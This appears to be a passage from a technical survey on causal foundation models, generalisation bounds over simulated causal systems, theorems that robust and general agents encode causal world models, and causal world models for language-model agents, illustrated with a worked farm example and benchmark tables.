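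The objective is lowest when q equals the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of the answer across the systems in the prior, with each system weighted by how well it explains D. The network thus learns to approximate the calculation that Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend doing explicitly. If the prior contains equal numbers of farms A and B, the posterior stays evenly split between effects of 0 and 2 at any sample size.

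The first three models treat this ambiguity differently. Do-PFN's prior includes systems with hidden confounders, so its answers become less certain when the data leave the effect open. CausalPFN's prior contains only systems with overlap and no hidden confounding. Its estimate provably converges to the true effect as the dataset grows if and only if all systems in the prior with the same observational distribution have the same effect. CausalFM has separate networks for three assumptions: no hidden confounding, an instrument, and a recorded variable that transmits the whole effect.

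Narrowing the prior makes the estimates more certain without adding information about the user's system. On the original farm, where nobody records soil quality, a network trained only on unconfounded systems would estimate the effect as 2 with almost no uncertainty, although the true effect is 1.

### Results on the job-training data

Stith and colleagues tested the three networks on a benchmark derived from LaLonde's job-training study. The benchmark's creators fitted generative models to the real trainees and to respondents from two national surveys, then simulated outcomes from recorded characteristics alone. The benchmark therefore has no hidden confounding, and every person's true effect is known. The table gives averages over ten simulated versions. The first two columns show the root-mean-square error of individual effects in thousands of dollars, and the next two show the error of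 the average effect as a share of its true size.

| Method | Individuals, survey 1 | Individuals, survey 2 | Average effect, survey 1 | Average effect, survey 2 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 8.97 | 14.00 | 17% | 24% | 18 s |
| Do-PFN | 11.96 | 20.20 | 88% | 89% | 115 s |
| CausalFM | 12.34 | 22.27 | 94% | 95% | 31 s |
| Separate models for treated and untreated | 9.04 | 13.65 | 28% | 4% | 1,803 s |
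| Inverse propensity weighting | – | – | 15% | 8% | – |

CausalPFN estimated individual effects about as well as a pair of carefully tuned conventional models, in a hundredth of the time. On the average effect, the other two networks did little better than always estimating zero, which has an error of 100%. Stith and colleagues attribute this to systematic shrinkage of the networks' estimates towards zero.

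The benchmark suits CausalPFN, whose prior also assumes no hidden confounding. Cresswell also helped to develop CausalPFN. The results are little evidence of how any of the networks would handle an unrecorded cause such as soil quality. Even without an unrecorded cause, the prior can bias the answers. According to the survey, Melnychuk and colleagues found such a bias in some existing models, linked it to priors that mostly generate weakly confounded systems, and proposed a correction. Stith and colleagues report that nobody has yet published a study of how good these priors are.

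### A generalisation bound over systems

The ordinary guarantee now applies, but each training case is a whole system. If the m simulated systems are independent draws from the prior π, then with high probability every network h in the class satisfies

R_π(h) ≤ average error on the m systems + C(H, m)

where R_π(h) is the expected interventional error on a new system from π, and C(H, m) is a capacity term for the class H. There is no causal gap to add, because the errors on both sides are already interventional. A developer can also hold back some simulated systems and measure R_π directly, or generate more systems until the capacity term is negligible.

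For squared error, R_π has two parts. If θ is the true answer for a system and θ̄(D) is the average answer among the prior's systems that produce dataset D, then

R_π(h) = E[(h(D) − θ̄(D))²] + E[Var(θ | D)]

Training on more systems reduces the first part of the error. The second part is the variation among systems that we cannot distinguish using the dataset, and no amount of training removes it. With equal numbers of farms A and B, this second part is 1.

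The average error can also be small when some errors are large. Suppose that 95% of the prior's farms are like farm A and 5% are like farm B. All of them produce the same records, so the best single answer is 1.9. The squared error is 0.01 on farms like A and 3.61 on farms like B, for an average of 0.19. A bound of 0.19 on the average error is correct, but the error on farm B is 19 times as large.

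Because squared errors can't be negative, an average of 0.19 means that at most 5.3% of the farms simulated from the prior can have an error of 3.61 or more. The share can be larger among real farms, and if half of those in a district are like B, the average error there is 1.81. The density-ratio bound applies to systems as it does to inputs. Farms like B are ten times as common in the district as in the prior, so the average error is at most 10 × 0.19 = 1.9. The bound gives no guarantee for a system unlike any in the prior. The real farms' records can't correct the prior's mix of A and B, and in the worst case the observational floor of Khanzadeh and colleagues still applies.

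Lopez-Paz, Muandet and colleagues (2015) had already developed a theory of this kind in *Towards a Learning Theory of Cause-Effect Inference*, for the simpler question of which of two variables causes the other. Each of their training cases is a dataset of two variables, labelled with the causal direction. They assume that each pair of data distribution and label is drawn independently from a single "mother distribution". Their method summarises each dataset by averaging certain functions of its points, then trains an ordinary classifier on the summaries.

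The bound limits how much worse the trained classifier can be than the best one in its class. This difference shrinks only if both the number of datasets and the number of points in each dataset grow, because the summary of a small dataset is noisy. Even the best classifier may have a high error. If all the relationships are linear and all the variables are normally distributed, either causal direction can produce the same distributions, and the classifier can do no better than guess the direction that is more common in the mother distribution. Causal foundation models estimate the size of an effect, which is harder than finding its direction, but a guarantee for them is also an average over the distribution that supplied the training systems.

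### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that if training produces a system that does well under many interventions, the system's choices must encode an approximate causal model. An agent here is anything that picks a decision to maximise a known payoff, so a classifier counts.

Suppose an agent chooses a crop for a field. Wheat pays 3 if the field is free of fungus and 0 if it isn't, and barley always pays 1. Liming the soil raises the probability that the field is free of fungus from 0.5 to 0.8. The agent can't inspect the field, but it knows which interventions have taken place. An observer who knows the payoffs but not the probabilities can infer the probabilities from the agent's choices.

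1. Someone limes the field. If p is the probability that a limed field is healthy, wheat is worth 3p on average. The agent plants wheat.
2. Someone limes the field and also infects it. Wheat is now worth nothing, so the agent plants barley.
3. Someone always limes the field and infects it with probability 1 − q. Wheat is worth 3pq, so the best crop changes from barley to wheat at q = 1/(3p).
4. The observer varies q and finds that the agent's choice changes at 0.417. Therefore p = 0.8.

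On unlimed fields the choice changes at 0.667, which gives a probability of 0.5. This differs from the probability on limed fields, so liming affects the fungus. When nobody interferes with the liming, the choice changes at 0.538, which gives a probability of 0.62, so 40% of fields must normally be limed. The observer now has the whole causal model without having measured the lime or the fungus. The general proof works the same way, starting with the variables that directly affect the payoff and moving back through their causes.

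The theorem requires the list of variables to include all common causes, although the agent need not observe them. The decision must not influence any variable that affects the payoff. This condition allows most prediction tasks but excludes an agent that changes its surroundings. The best decision must depend on the distribution of the variables, and the agent must do well under every "local" intervention and every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant. Under these conditions, in almost all decision problems, an optimal agent's choices determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff.

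Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also allow the agent some regret, meaning that its average payoff can fall short of the best possible by up to δ. They prove that the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. In the crop example, the agent can now switch crops at any q for which the two crops' values differ by at most δ, so the observer's estimate of p lies between p/(1 + δ) and p/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.1, the estimates are between 0.73 and 0.89 for limed fields and between 0.45 and 0.56 for unlimed ones, so the observer can still see that liming has an effect. With δ above about 0.23, only 8% of the highest payoff, the agent could switch at the same q in both cases, and the observer could not tell whether liming had any effect.

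Richens and Everitt tested the extraction procedure on 1,000 random simulated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. They recovered a causal graph and a joint distribution from the choices of agents with different levels of regret, and compared the errors with those of random guessing. The experiment did not test whether ordinary training produces agents good enough for the procedure to work.

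They also prove the reverse: an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret under these interventions. Low regret across all of them is therefore possible only if the training data and the learner's assumptions determine the causal model. For example, a classifier that must keep working after an intervention on either the features or the labels needs data or assumptions that determine which causes which. Unlabelled features from the changed settings can help, because changing the labels alters the distribution of the features only if the labels cause the features.

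### Many goals versus many environments

The theorem excludes agents whose actions change their surroundings, such as robots. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers these agents but requires a different kind of generality, in which the agent must be able to pursue many goals in the same environment. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action. The agent fully observes the environment's state, and its probability of success on any goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

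The agent's choices then determine the probability P that an action in one state leads to another state, up to an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof again uses a switch between two options. The agent has to repeat an action in the same state n times, and its goal is either that a particular result occurs at most r times or that it occurs more than r times. The agent's behaviour reveals which goal it is pursuing. An optimal agent pursues the more likely one, so its choice changes when r reaches the median number of occurrences. For example, if the result has a probability of 0.3 and the agent repeats the action 100 times, its choice changes at r = 30.

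For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and 0.024 for goals of 1,001 steps. For a rare result with P = 0.001, the bound at 101 steps is 0.0047, almost five times the probability, so a competent agent may know very little about rare events. Agents that pursue only the immediate next state need no world model, because Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for all such goals whatever the transition probabilities.

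In their experiment, they trained agents on random behaviour in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

This kind of world model contains less causal knowledge than the one in the crop example. Suppose a model gives the joint probabilities of next month's soil moisture and weeds, depending on whether a farmer ploughs a field. The farmer can use it to decide whether to plough, whatever combination of moisture and weeds they want. But it doesn't show whether moisture affects weeds or weeds affect moisture, which the farmer needs to know if a neighbour starts pumping water onto the field. An agent must know the effects of its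 own actions to pursue many goals, and it must also know how the variables affect one another to keep doing well when somebody else changes the environment.

### Do the theorems apply to real agents?

The 2024 theorem covers a very broad range of interventions, but an agent that handles only a few of them may have learned no causal model. In the crop example, wheat is worth 2.4 on limed fields and 1.5 on unlimed ones, compared with 1 for barley. An agent that always plants wheat has zero regret on both, even if it knows nothing about the effect of liming. Only the mixtures, in which the two crops are worth almost the same, show whether an agent knows that effect. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle fewer interventions to encode part of the causal model, but they haven't proved how much.

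The theorem would also apply to a lookup table that listed the best crop for every mixture. The table would determine the causal model, but choosing a crop from the table would not involve using that model. Richens and colleagues likewise note that their result proves that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. To extract the model, an observer must know the payoffs and query the agent under many carefully chosen interventions, including some on variables that may be impossible to change. The observer could describe the interventions to the agent instead of carrying them out, but the answers would reveal the true causal model only if the agent would also do well in the real cases.

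TabPFN, the pretrained model for tables, learns from simulated causal systems, but only to predict outcomes without interventions. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) trained a small second network to recover causal graphs from TabPFN's internal values. On new simulated systems, the second network did better than several standard algorithms, and TabPFN's middle layers were the most informative. However, the second network learned from the true graphs, and half of the test data came from interventions. The result doesn't show that TabPFN uses this causal information in its predictions. In their developers' own comparisons, Do-PFN and CausalPFN did better on causal tasks than general models for tables.

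### Does giving an agent a causal model help?

*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) studies language-model agents that operate several connected services, such as payment and shipping. Many of these agents use a world model that predicts the next state from recorded sequences. If a hidden cause influences both the agent's actions and the results, this model has the same kind of extra error under intervention as the predictor 2x on the original farm.

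Song and Cai split the comparison between a causal model and the sequence predictor into two parts:

advantage of the causal model ≥ confounding error that reaches the outcome − ε × (sum of effect strengths)²

Here ε is an upper bound on the squared error in the causal model's description of each service, and the sum runs over all the services that influence the outcome. Suppose the confounding error is 0.25, ε is 0.04 and each effect has strength 1. With two services, the guaranteed advantage is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. With three, it is 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11, so the causal model is not guaranteed to be better.

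The guarantee also requires the model to include every real link between services. By the paper's formula, with ten links and a 20% chance that a trial reveals a given link, 27 trials per link are enough to find all of them with 95% probability. More trials remove this source of error but not the errors in describing each service. The formula doesn't cover false links. The theorem's rule accepts a link after a single match, so if an unrelated pair of services matches by chance in 1% of trials, the rule has a 24% chance of accepting it over 27 trials.

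In simulations, strengthening the confounding from 0 to 1 raised the sequence predictor's squared error from 0.04 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal graph stayed at 0.04. The table shows the share of tasks that real language-model agents completed on three benchmarks, the first made up of simulated household tasks and the other two of customer service tasks.

| World model | Household | Retail | Airline |
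|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| Sequence predictor | 37.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| True causal graph | 42.5% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| Song and Cai's method | 49.6% | 54.9% | 39.1% |

On the 134 household tasks, the true graph gave one more success than no world model, and on the airline tasks it did worse than the sequence predictor. The paper's own method learns the graph from the results of actions, checks each proposed action against it and reports the outcome to the agent, so its gains may come partly from the checks and feedback. These results have no confidence intervals, and the paper describes such results as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings. In another customer service test, highlighting the agent's current goal raised its success rate from 45% to 75% with the same true graph, so much of the benefit depended on whether the language model used causal information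 it already had.
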